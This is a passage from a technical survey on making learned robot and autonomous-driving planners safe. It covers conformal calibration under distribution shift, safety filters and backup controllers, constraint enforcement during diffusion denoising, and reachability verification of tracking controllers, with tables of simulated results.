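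Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the region during use, enlarging it after each miss and shrinking it slightly after each success. It doesn't need a model of the shift, but it needs feedback on its errors soon after they occur. *SCORE* notes that this is impossible during a single flight through an unknown space. The method also controls only the long-run share of misses. A 5% miss rate allows 50 misses in 1,000 steps, and all of them could fall in the five seconds when the robot passes a person.

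Robust conformal prediction enlarges the region in advance to cover every shift up to a chosen size. Engineers need to know only how large the change could be, not what will change. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that separates small changes affecting every run from large changes affecting a few. Suppose every error may grow by up to 3 cm and 2% of runs may also change arbitrarily. With the 99 runs from before, it is enough to take the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th and add 3 cm.

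### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

A robust region that covers every kind of traffic may be so large that it leaves the robot little room to move. Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the region small by producing new calibration data for the conditions the robot currently observes. They assume that the shift depends on a nuisance parameter, a quantity the robot can measure, such as traffic density or visibility.

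Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers train a diffusion model on data from a range of conditions. Given the nuisance parameter, the time, the forecast step and the road user, it generates typical forecast errors. Generating errors is much faster than generating whole trajectories.
2. In use, the robot measures the nuisance parameter, and the model generates several hundred artificial scores for it. Each is the largest error over all times, forecast steps and road users, after scaling.
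3. The planner takes the usual quantile C of these scores and adds a margin Δ for the difference between the artificial and the real scores. The radius of each region is σ × (C + Δ), where σ is the scale of the errors for that forecast step.
4. The planner optimises its path around the regions and replans at every step.

If the margin is large enough and the planner finds a solution at every step, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. To choose the margin, the researchers either compare the artificial scores with a few real trajectories from the new conditions or calculate a limit from the diffusion model's training error. For conditions without data, they combine data from the most similar known conditions.

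The researchers tested the method in ORCA, in a two-lane corridor. The robot had to reach its goal while one obstacle came towards it in its own lane and a second moved in the other lane. They created ten shifted environments by slightly raising the obstacles' speeds and moving their goals sideways in equal steps. The nuisance parameter was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. They trained the diffusion model on every second environment and kept the other five for testing. The artificial scores were closest to the real ones when the model received the correct nuisance parameter.

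When the robot followed its first plan to the end, the method of Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated once before the shift, led to frequent violations. Using artificial data without a margin also led to some violations. With either way of choosing the margin, safety was close to perfect in all ten environments and coverage met the 90% target. Replanning prevented many of the collisions even where coverage had dropped, so the methods differed less in safety when the robot replanned.

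Optimising the path took about 42 milliseconds per step. The whole step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial scores, which the researchers found sufficient for 90% coverage. They consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated robot acted every 125 milliseconds, so a real robot acting at that rate would need to complete each step within that time.

Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge, and that engineers may have to treat it as a setting to tune. They leave two cases to future work: conditions that keep changing during use, and obstacles that react to the robot.

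The results also provide little evidence about larger shifts, because four of the five test environments lay between training environments and the fifth was only one step outside them. The formula for the margin limits an average distance between artificial and real errors (the 2-Wasserstein distance), but the margin in the experiments requires a limit on the largest distance. As with the earlier margin bound, a small average can hide a few large errors. Engineers also have to choose the nuisance parameter in advance, so a planner that measures only traffic density would not detect a lane closure.

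### When other people react to the planner

A planner can cause a distribution shift by using its new safety distance. Suppose engineers record how pedestrians behave around a robot that passes close to them. After the engineers calibrate the circles, the robot keeps further away. The pedestrians walk differently in response, so the recorded errors no longer match the ones the robot now encounters. If the engineers recalibrate, the radius changes, which changes the robot's path and the pedestrians' behaviour again.

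Binny and Dixit simulated this with vehicles that forecast and avoid each other. They compared planning without a safety region, calibrating once with 1,000 runs, and calibrating repeatedly with 250 runs per round. In another variant, they also retrained the forecasting model in each round. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

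| Vehicles and method | Permitted misses | Measured misses | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no region | none set | not measured | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two, calibrated repeatedly | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, also retrained | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, no region | none set | not measured | 35.2% | 24.5% |
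| Three, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, calibrated repeatedly | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, also retrained | 10% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration made the regions far too large, and some runs ended in a deadlock. With three vehicles, all using such regions, the forecasts missed four times as often as permitted. Engineers therefore can't correct for reactions by always adding or always removing some distance. The miss rate was measured over individual forecasts, whereas the calibration concerns the largest error in a run, so the share of runs with at least one miss could be higher.

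Binny and Dixit prove that repeated calibration settles if a change in the regions always causes a smaller change in the next ones. With three vehicles, the regions seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again when the researchers continued without retraining. The guarantee applies only once the regions have settled, and until then the robot drives with regions that may be wrong.

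Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee in every round. They begin with a radius large enough to be safe and reduce it gradually. Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest data suggest. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is

(q + κ × r)/(1 + κ),

where κ limits how far other agents' paths can change, through the robot's new plan, for each metre of change in the radius. In a simulation with five other quadcopters, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. By the fifth update it had fallen to about 1 m.

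Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, using a forecast that ignored this reaction. The target was 90% coverage, but calibrating once gave coverage close to zero. Recalibrating in every round without the extra margin also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, though it recovered later. With the margin, coverage stayed on target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. The quadcopters never collided under any of the methods, which the researchers attribute to the other quadcopters having learned in training to avoid collisions.

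The method depends on a valid κ, which engineers can calculate only if they can put an upper bound on how strongly others react. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter test did not meet this condition, but the radius still settled. The most restrictive assumption is that reactions are gradual. A pedestrian who waits while a car approaches at 20 km/h but steps out when it slows to 19 km/h violates this assumption, because a tiny change in the car's plan switches the pedestrian from one mode to another.

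## Safety filters and constrained generation

A conformal region gives the distance a robot should keep from a pedestrian, but nothing in a learned planner forces the robot to keep it. A safety filter enforces that distance by checking each action the planner proposes and replacing any that would lead to a violation, usually with the closest action that would not. Because the filter is separate from the planner, engineers can add a constraint that no demonstration contained, such as avoiding a vase on the expert's usual path, without retraining the planner.

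### Three types of filter

A filter has to intervene while a safe action still exists. In the first section's example of a car approaching a wall, 5 m away was already too late. The three main types of filter differ in how they find the last moment when intervening still helps.

A control barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. The filter accepts an action only if

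rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at h = 0 not at all. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, restate the basic theorem: if h starts at zero or above and a sufficiently smooth controller always satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's proposal, which takes very little computation.

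For a robot whose speed v the controller can set directly, h can be the distance d to the obstacle ahead. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ d, so the robot may drive at 2 m/s from 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s from half a metre. A car can't change its speed instantly, so its h has to include the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce. Under full braking h stays constant, so a permitted action always exists. Finding such a function is easy for one wall straight ahead. As Jun and Joa note, it can be difficult for complex constraints, and this is the main cost of the method.

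Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the function instead of relying on an engineer to find it. For every state, it calculates the smallest clearance the robot will ever have under the best possible control and the worst-case disturbances. The robot can stay safe from exactly those states where this value is not negative. The filter leaves the planner's actions unchanged inside this set and overrides them only at its edge. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the idea to rules about the order and timing of events, with a filter that intervenes only when the planner's action would break the rule.

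The guarantee covers the worst case, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and four need 100 million. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ grid points.

At every step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that stays close to the planner's proposal, satisfies the constraints over the next N steps, and ends in a state from which a backup controller can keep the robot safe. The robot executes only the first action of each sequence. The filter does not need a function covering the whole state space.

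The condition on the final state is essential. Take a robot that drives at 3 m/s towards a wall 4 m away and can brake at 1 m/s². A filter that checks only the next second would let it continue, because it would still be 1 m from the wall at the end of that second. But the robot needs 4.5 m to stop, so it would hit the wall even if it braked immediately. A predictive filter must also solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step, and the solver may find only a locally best solution, or none in time.

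### Backup controllers and the assumptions behind them

A backup controller, such as braking to a standstill, lets a filter extend its guarantee from one step to a whole run. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) proves this for stationary obstacles and an exact model of the robot. The robot executes a new plan only if the plan and the braking afterwards are safe. If no new plan passes this check, the robot brakes along the path that has already passed. In either case it still has a safe way to stop, a property called recursive feasibility, so the same argument applies at the next step.

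*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) applies this principle to robot arms working next to people. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter calculates everywhere the person and the arm could be during the planned motion and the stop that follows. If these regions overlap, the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. In a variant for close cooperation, the arm may touch the person as long as its kinetic energy stays below the limits for pain and injury.

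Braking is not always the best response, so *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several backup policies in parallel and uses one whose predicted path satisfies the constraints. Its guarantee holds only if the backup policies have already been separately proven safe.

All of these guarantees depend on four assumptions:

- The model of the robot is correct, or its errors stay within a known limit. If a filter assumes brakes of 7.5 m/s², it starts to stop a car from 15 m/s when the wall is 15 m away. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the car hits the wall at 8.7 m/s.
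- The filter contains every constraint that matters. In one of Moroncelli and Roveda's tests, a filter kept a simulated quadrotor out of a no-fly zone in every run, but its changes to the thrust made the quadrotor crash in 56% of runs.
- Perception reports every relevant object. Römer and colleagues assume position measurements with bounded errors, as well as limits on how fast the objects can move and accelerate.
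- A safe backup exists. When Moroncelli and Roveda tested a braking backup with a crossing pedestrian, all 50 contacts happened after the robot had stopped. Standing still may be acceptable for a slow robot, but it can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

### When a filter leaves the robot safe but stuck

A filter can also cause a distribution shift, because pushing the robot sideways around an obstacle may take it away from the demonstrated states. Römer and colleagues measured the effect on three simulated manipulation tasks with a moving obstacle. With a control barrier function as the filter, a diffusion policy completed only 4% of runs. With their own filter, which slows the arm without changing its path, it completed 69 to 72%, depending on whether the filter allowed gentle contact. The same controller with the safety check switched off completed 70%, so the check had almost no effect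 on completion. The policy's inputs were camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so they stayed similar to those in the demonstrations when the arm slowed down.

Slowing down doesn't help if the obstacle stays where it is. In the running example, suppose the planner gives the right-hand route a weight of 90% and the left-hand route 10%, each with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Someone then parks a trolley to the right of the obstacle, leaving only y ≤ −0.5 free. A filter that minimises the squared distance to the preferred route, y = 1, returns y = −0.5, which leaves no clearance at the obstacle's left edge. If the filter looks ahead only a second or two, it can't find this solution, because the robot can't reach the other side in that time. The closest safe path then ends in front of the trolley, and the robot waits there indefinitely.

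Jun and Joa avoid this by comparing the path with the planner's whole output distribution. For a Gaussian mixture with weights w_k, their filter minimises

−log(w₁ × N₁(x) + … + w_M × N_M(x))

over all trajectories x that satisfy the dynamics and the constraints, where N_k(x) is the density of mode k. In the example, this gives y = −1, the centre of the left-hand route. The right-hand mode has practically no density there, despite its larger weight.

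The objective is derived from the relative entropy between the filter's output distribution and the mixture. Relative entropy measures how much one distribution differs from another, and here it penalises outputs that are unlikely under the mixture. The filter therefore produces one likely manoeuvre instead of a compromise between two.

The tests took place in a simulated 30 by 20 m car park with four possible goals. The two alternatives tested were a single-mode filter, which follows only the highest-weighted mode, and a parallel filter, which corrects each mode separately and executes the one with the highest predicted reward over the horizon. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side with the highest initial weights. A run succeeded if the car reached any goal within 50 seconds without a collision.

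| Filter | Blocked, 1 s horizon | Blocked, 2 s horizon | Open, 1 s horizon | Open, 2 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Parallel | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Mixture | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The car never collided under any filter, so the failed runs were those in which it stopped or ran out of time. Jun and Joa show the unfiltered policy only in two illustrated runs, and it collides in both. The parallel filter considers every mode, but the car still gets stuck because the reward over one or two seconds doesn't show which manoeuvre will eventually reach a goal. The parallel filter is also slower. With four modes and a 2 s horizon, it took 237 to 351 ms per step on average, compared with about 81 ms for the mixture filter. Only the mixture filter was fast enough for the simulation's 100 ms time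 step.

These results show that the mixture filter makes much better progress than the alternatives, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe. One hundred runs without a collision put an upper limit of about 3% on the collision rate, and there is no proof of a lower limit because the filter lacks recursive feasibility. The tests also used only stationary obstacles. The solver finds only locally optimal trajectories, so it could miss the free route in a harder scene.

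### Drawing several plans and certifying them

A diffusion policy can generate many plans, though it doesn't return a mixture with known weights. In Moroncelli and Roveda's method, CAST, the policy generates N action chunks from different noise samples, and a certificate checks each one. A critic, a set of small networks trained to predict whether the task will succeed, then ranks the certified chunks, and the robot executes the top-ranked one. If no chunk passes, the robot uses a conventional filter or a backup.

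The feasible fraction β is the probability that a single sample passes the check. The probability that at least one of N independent samples passes, called the availability, is

1 − (1 − β)ᴺ.

If the trolley leaves only the left-hand route free and the planner chooses that route 10% of the time, β is about 0.1. The probability that eight samples include a usable plan is then 57%, and reaching 99% takes 44 samples. For β = 0.01, the probability with eight samples is only 8%. If the policy has collapsed onto the right-hand route, β is close to zero.

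When a certified sample exists, the robot executes something the policy itself produced. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that the relative entropy between the executed chunks and the original policy then lies between

log(1/β) and log(1/β) + log N.

Any method that produces only certified chunks must differ from the policy by at least the first term. Choosing among the certified chunks adds at most log N, because the critic can't make any chunk more than N times as likely as it would be if the robot executed the first certified sample. For β = 0.1 and N = 8, the exact limit on this factor is only 1.4. A conventional filter often moves actions exactly onto the constraint's boundary, where the policy's samples land with probability zero. The relative entropy is then infinite, even if the correction is tiny and harmless.

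Safety comes from the certificate alone. A chunk passes if the predicted clearance, minus margins for prediction errors, stays non-negative at every step. If the real errors stay within these margins, no executed certified chunk breaks the constraint, however bad the critic is. With margins from conformal calibration, the guarantee for a whole run is

P(violation) ≤ ε + P(the robot's own prediction error uses up the remaining clearance).

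The calibration controls only ε. The guarantee also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how the hazard moves, which is reasonable for a swinging crane but not for the pedestrians in the last section, who reacted to the car's plan.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to move a can while satisfying a constraint that was missing from its training data. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs in which the arm completed the task without ever violating the constraint.

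| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Effort budget | Ceiling and wall | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34 | 28 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| Filter on the final action | 61 | 49 | 37 | 47 | 53 |
| Projection during denoising | 60 | 51 | 39 | 45 | 52 |
| Certified sample, no critic | 60 | 53 | 39 | 47 | 49 |
| Rank first, then filter | 89 | 81 | 46 | 72 | 86 |
| Certify first, then rank (CAST) | 89 | 85 | 70 | 79 | 86 |

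The conventional filter had already reduced the share of runs with a violation from as much as 73.5% to at most 2.5%, and CAST reduced it to at most 0.5%. Most of CAST's advantage comes from the critic. Using it to choose the best of eight samples raised task success from 56% to 91%, even without any constraint. Certifying before ranking mattered mainly under the effort budget, where a filter has to change the chunk the critic ranks highest so much that the chunk often no longer works. Drawing more samples can lower task success, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad chunk that the critic scores too highly. In the moving-obstacle task, success fell by ten percentage points with 32 samples instead of eight.

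The tests don't fully match the theory. In the moving-obstacle task, the certificate covered only the four steps of each chunk and no backup. When no sample passed, the arm executed a correction that did not have to pass the certificate check. In a second task, fitting a nut onto a peg, violations occurred only in runs that included an uncertified correction of this kind, and the 554 runs that used only certified chunks had none.

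### Dead ends after a safe step

A chunk can pass the check and still lead the robot to a place where the only chunks that pass are ones that brake. Moroncelli and Roveda tested this with a simulated wheeled robot that can go around an obstacle on either side, much like the robot in the running example. A forbidden zone blocked one route. The first chunks towards the zone were safe, but once the robot had committed to that side, only braking chunks were certified. With CAST, the robot stopped short of the goal in 15% of runs and succeeded in 81%. With a predictive safety filter with a 20-step horizon, it succeeded in 75%.

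An extended version, CAST-V, simulates what could happen after each candidate chunk to estimate the probability that the policy will keep finding certified chunks over the next eight decisions. It avoids candidates with a low probability, which raised success to 99%. Looking only one, two or four decisions ahead gave 80 to 83%, because the dead end was often further away. Drawing 1,024 samples without looking ahead reduced success to 14%, again because of the critic's errors.

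The simulations make each decision 10 to 50 times slower. A network trained on records of earlier runs can replace them, and it reached 95%. On the quadrotor with the no-fly zone, the same approach succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 44% for the conventional filter.

All these versions can choose only among behaviours that the policy generates. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that, as the number of samples grows, the best achievable probability of keeping a certified option available approaches either one or zero. It approaches zero wherever the policy practically never generates the chunks needed, even if a person could easily steer the robot out.

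### Enforcing constraints while the plan takes shape

A diffusion policy builds its plan in many denoising steps, so engineers can enforce constraints during these steps instead of checking the finished plan. SafeDiffuser, an early method of this kind, treats each denoising step as a small movement of every waypoint and applies the barrier condition to that movement. The waypoints start as random noise, often inside obstacles, and the condition drives them out before denoising ends.

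The method can trap a waypoint that lands to the left of an obstacle early in denoising, so that it can't cross later even if the rest of the path goes right. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose two variants that loosen the constraint at first and tighten it towards the end. In their maze test, all three versions satisfied the constraints up to rounding errors, but the average task score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8, and each denoising step took 0.107 seconds instead of 0.007.

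Satisfying the constraint at every waypoint does not make the drive safe, because a car may be unable to follow the waypoints. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, therefore check the motion that would result from the plan. At each denoising step, their method does the following:

1. It estimates the finished plan from the current noisy one.
2. It simulates how a car would follow this plan, using a simple model of steering and speed.
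3. It keeps the steering and reduces the speed wherever the car would come too close to another vehicle's predicted position.
4. It adds noise to the corrected plan again and continues denoising.

A permitted speed always exists, because a stationary car can't reduce its distance to others by its own motion. This proof places no limit on how hard the car has to brake, and another car can still drive into it.

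*Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (Jung, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) introduces JM2D, a method for avoiding plans that leave the backup controller no safe manoeuvre. JM2D generates a plan and a backup manoeuvre together and gives more weight to compatible pairs. The researchers tested it in a maze whose walls were thicker than in training. With a good backup, JM2D succeeded in 94% of runs and an ordinary filter with the same backup in 90%, but the filter intervened in 52% of time steps, compared with 24% for JM2D. When the backup could accelerate only in certain directions, the filter's success rate fell to 60–62%, while JM2D succeeded in 76–88% of runs. Joint sampling makes compatible pairs more likely but does not guarantee them, so the robot still needs a separate check before it moves.

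Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, argue that only the final plan should have to satisfy the constraints, not the noisy intermediate plans. At each step, they predict the finished plan, find the closest plan that satisfies the constraints, and shift the noisy plan by the difference. The final plan is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints if the last optimisation problem has a solution and the solver finds it.

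*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate how far a planned path intrudes into other road users' space, and corrects the path during denoising. Qiu and colleagues prove safety for an idealised process with exact distances and infinitely small steps, but say the proof doesn't directly carry over to the network they use.

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in how well they work:

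| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it requires | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | Waypoints of the plan | The barrier condition holds at every denoising step | 4% and 0% of runs without a collision in two mazes, as tested by Giaretta and colleagues |
| PC-Diffuser | Simulated motion of the car | Correct forecasts and sufficient braking | Collisions in 10.3% of 68 scenarios in which the original planner always collided |
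| JM2D | Only the separate check | A valid backup | No violations, 76 to 94% success |
| DiRecT | The final plan | A solution to the last optimisation problem | 97% and 94% of runs safe in the same two mazes, 100% with a robot arm |
| BridgeGuard | An idealised process | Exact distances and infinitely small steps | Driving success up from 75.0 to 76.4% with one planner and from 58.2 to 74.1% with another |

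SafeDiffuser has by far the worst result here despite having one of the strongest theorems, because the theorem covers the plan, while Giaretta and colleagues counted collisions of a ball tracking that plan. The 3% and 6% of runs that remained unsafe with DiRecT may have the same cause, since the ball can stray from a valid plan. The next section covers guarantees for this tracking step.

It remains unclear whether enforcing constraints during denoising is better than correcting the finished plan. Ku and Lyu found a collision rate of 16.9% when they corrected only at the end and 10.3% when they corrected at every step, a difference of four or five scenarios out of 68. In Moroncelli and Roveda's tests, the two approaches performed almost equally.

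Computing time also limits which methods a robot can use. PC-Diffuser produced about two plans a second, a fifth as many as the planner without it. DiRecT needed 0.7 seconds per plan for the robot arm, but 18 and 98 seconds in the two mazes. CAST drew and checked its eight samples for the can task in 15 milliseconds.

### Missed obstacles and the checks in deployed cars

No filter can avoid an obstacle that perception has missed. If the cameras fail to detect a pedestrian, the filter has no constraint for that person and will approve a plan that leads through them. If this causes a collision in 1 run in 10,000, the violation probability is at least that high, however good the filter is.

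A safety filter helps most when its errors are independent of the planner's. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous plan in 1 run in 1,000, and the filter wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 dangerous plans. If the errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through in one run in a million. But if 1% of the dangerous plans result from objects missing from the perception data that both the planner and the filter use, the rate is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times higher.

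The onboard layer that monitors Waymo's trajectories, mentioned in the first section, is a second check of this kind. It checks a planner that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as a generative model. Waymo argues that it is hard to understand how a car reaches its decisions when a single network turns pixels into steering commands, and calls the separate layer non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, gives another reason for the layer: "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate".

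Waymo's layer is AI-based, so it may detect dangers that nobody has written down as a formula, but the proofs for conventional filters don't automatically apply to it.

Waymo described the layer in December 2025, eleven months before its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. A closed lane can be empty for hundreds of metres, so a filter that checks only for collisions would approve a plan to drive along it. To reject the plan, the filter would need a rule against entering closed lanes, and the perception system would have to detect from the cones and signs that the lane is closed.

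## Formal verification of the controller that follows the plan

Some of the guarantees in the last section covered the planned path but not the motion of the robot following it, and a ball tracking valid plans still hit the maze walls. Formal verification aims for a worst-case guarantee on this motion, which holds for every permitted starting state and disturbance.

### What a verification tool computes

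A reachable set contains every state the robot could be in at a given step. Suppose the robot follows the right-hand route, y = 1, and starts at most 5 cm away from it. At each step, its controller removes 10% of the deviation and a gust can add up to 1 cm. The largest possible deviation is 5.5 cm after one step and never exceeds 10 cm. Under any sequence of such gusts, the robot therefore stays between y = 0.9 and y = 1.1, well clear of the obstacle's edge at y = 0.5.

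If the controller is a neural network, computing the exact set is intractable, so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. For a network G and a box of possible inputs z, they find two linear functions such that

Ψz + α ≤ G(z) ≤ Φz + β

for every z in the box. A common type of neuron returns max(0, x). If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the lowest straight line that stays above this function is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 the line gives 0.5, although the neuron returns 0. Gaps like this add up over the neurons and over the steps of the run.

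Suppose the tool overestimates the remaining deviation by 20% at each step. It then multiplies the deviation by 1.08 instead of 0.9, and the computed set touches the obstacle after 17 steps, even though the real robot never strays more than 10 cm. A computed set that stays clear of all obstacles proves safety, but an overlap may mean either that the robot can collide or only that the set is too large.

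Nath and colleagues tested a learned planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and found that its simulated paths stayed bounded while the computed sets grew without limit. They put the practical limit for verifying a controller in a loop at a few hundred neurons, whereas generative planners often have millions of parameters. Bounding all steps at once and splitting the starting region into smaller boxes both give tighter sets but take more computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compares the scalability and speed of current tools.

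For small networks, the sets can reveal dangers that testing would easily miss. In one of Nath and colleagues' scenarios, a million simulated quadcopter flights produced only seven collisions, but the computed set overlapped the obstacle, which immediately showed that safety was unproven.

### Verified plans from a planner too large to verify

Nath and colleagues don't try to verify the planner. They treat each plan it generates as a fixed list of points and verify only the small network that steers the robot along them. Their method has five steps:

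1. The planner generates reference plans for the task, and the method discards any that collide or miss the goal.
2. Engineers train one tracking controller with at most 100 neurons. Its inputs are the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points of the plan, so the same controller can follow many different plans.
3. For each plan, a verification tool computes the reachable sets over the whole run, covering all permitted starting states and disturbances.
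4. If these sets stay inside the safe set and end inside the goal region, the plan goes into a library.
5. In use, the planner generates a new plan, and the robot follows the library plan closest to it.

The largest test used a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, which had to fly around a sphere with a radius of 1 m. The controller had 16 hidden neurons. Computing the reachable sets for one plan took 2,153 seconds (about 36 minutes) for a 5-second flight. The guarantee covers starting positions up to 10 cm from the intended one along each axis, with no deviation in the other nine variables.

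The table compares the library with two simpler ways of using the same planners. The first two rows come from a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, and the third comes from a simulated wheeled robot.

| Planner | Safe when executing new plans without feedback | Safe when tracking new plans | Share of the starting region certified with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 78.5% of 126 plans | 94.4% | 100% |
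| Flow | 68.5% of 108 plans | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model | not given | 16% of 50 trials | 100% |

The vision-language model received an image and a text prompt and returned waypoints. The small controller tracked its plans in both cases, so the rise from 16% to 100% came from rejecting bad plans. However, the 16% is a share of trials, while the 100% comes from a proof covering every start in a region that extends only 5 cm from the intended position along each axis.

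The proof also requires a correct map of the obstacles and a model of the robot whose errors stay within the disturbance limits. In some tests, the model was a neural network trained on recorded motion. The certificate then applies to that network, and holds for the real robot only if the disturbance limits cover the difference between them. A real wheeled robot stayed inside the computed sets in two demonstrations.

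### Several routes, and scenes outside the library

Nath and colleagues store several verified plans because a robot with only one would always take the same route. In one test, a diffusion planner could send the quadcopter above or below an obstacle, and a library of two plans was enough to reproduce the planner's behaviour well.

The robot follows the stored plan nearest to the newly generated one, so the library can roughly preserve the planner's mode weights. This also handles plans that fall in the bridge region. If the planner in the running example generates a path through y = 0.1, inside the obstacle, the robot follows the nearest verified plan, at y = 1. But if a mode has no verified plan, the robot never follows that mode, and its share of the runs goes to other modes.

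How many plans does a library need? Let p be the probability that a randomly generated plan lies close enough to a particular safe plan. Nath and colleagues prove that the library contains such a close match with probability at least 1 − α after

log(1/α)/p

independent draws. For α = 5%, this is about 3/p, the same rule as for clean test runs. If p is 1%, it takes 300 draws. At 36 minutes each, computing their reachable sets one after another would take about 7.5 days. A p of 0.1% would take 75 days. The theorem assumes that there are no disturbances and that all plans near the chosen one can also be verified. Too small a library costs variety, but every plan in it is still safe under the assumptions of the certificate.

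When the obstacles move, the stored reachable sets still correctly describe the robot's motion, so engineers only have to check them against the new map. This check took 0.12 seconds for a whole grid of starting positions. If someone parks a trolley on the right, the check removes the plans that go right and leaves those that go left.

Sometimes no stored plan passes this check, or the robot starts outside the covered region. In either case, the method has no certified plan, and Nath and colleagues don't define a fallback. Their selection rule simply returns the nearest stored plan, so engineers would have to add the check and a backup such as braking, and prove the backup safe.

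### Learning how the expert corrects errors

Reachable sets require a separate computation for every plan. A stability certificate instead shows that deviations stay small because the system corrects them. But a cloned planner may not have learned the expert's corrections.

*TaSIL* (Taylor series imitation learning; Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by training the planner on the expert's derivatives as well as the expert's actions. A derivative describes how the expert's action would change if the state were slightly different, for example how much harder the expert would steer right if the robot were 2 cm further left. In the earlier example of systems A and B, the derivative is the reaction strength a, which the ordinary demonstrations left undetermined.

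The method covers self-induced shift. Its theorem assumes that the system is stable while the expert steers, so runs from different starting states converge. If the effect of a disturbance is at most proportional to its size, matching first derivatives is enough. Keeping the planner within a distance ε of the expert's run with probability 1 − δ then takes a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to

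1/(ε × δ).

If the expert always stays 0.5 m from the obstacle, setting ε just below 0.5 m makes δ an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million would take about 50,000 times as many demonstrations.

In simulations with walking robots, including a humanoid, behaviour cloning with first derivatives nearly matched or exceeded DAgger and DART. The experts were trained neural networks, which have computable derivatives. With other experts, one can estimate the derivatives from their actions in slightly shifted states, but this requires extra actions that a recording of a human driver doesn't contain.

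### Model errors and disturbances

TaSIL's guarantee assumes that the robot moves as it did in the demonstrations. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to wind, sensor-independent random forces and errors in the robot's model. Its architecture, DRIP, places an adaptive controller, which needs no training, underneath the learned policy. The controller predicts the robot's next state from the known model and attributes any difference between the prediction and the measured state to an unknown force. It then adds a smoothed command to counteract that force.

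They split the average distance between the real robot and the expert into two parts and prove that, at every moment,

average distance ≤ ρ_TaSIL + ρ_L1.

The first term bounds the effect of imitation errors and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second bounds the effect of disturbances, model errors and different starting states, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. If the sum is 5 cm and the expert keeps half a metre away from the obstacle, then by the earlier margin argument the probability of a collision at any one moment is at most 10%, though the bound for a whole run would be weaker.

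The theorem requires known limits on how quickly the unknown forces grow with the state. The nominal model must be accurate on the expert's runs, and all runs of this model under the expert's control must converge at a known rate. The policy's runs must stay bounded, which Gahlawat and colleagues say TaSIL training doesn't directly ensure. They tested DRIP on a simulated system with four state variables, using 20 training runs and 100 test runs. With disturbances, the TaSIL policy alone became unstable, while adding the adaptive controller kept it close to the expert. The test had no obstacles, so it measured tracking but not safety.

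Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add safety constraints to this design. During training, they match the policy to the expert under the worst distribution of states within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expert's path. They also penalise the policy when its predicted next state comes too close to a boundary. For a single straight boundary and a permitted violation probability δ, the required margin is

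ρ/√δ.

With ρ = 1 cm, this is 10 cm for δ = 1% and 10 m for δ = one in a million. The root-mean-square distances in the earlier table follow the same rule.

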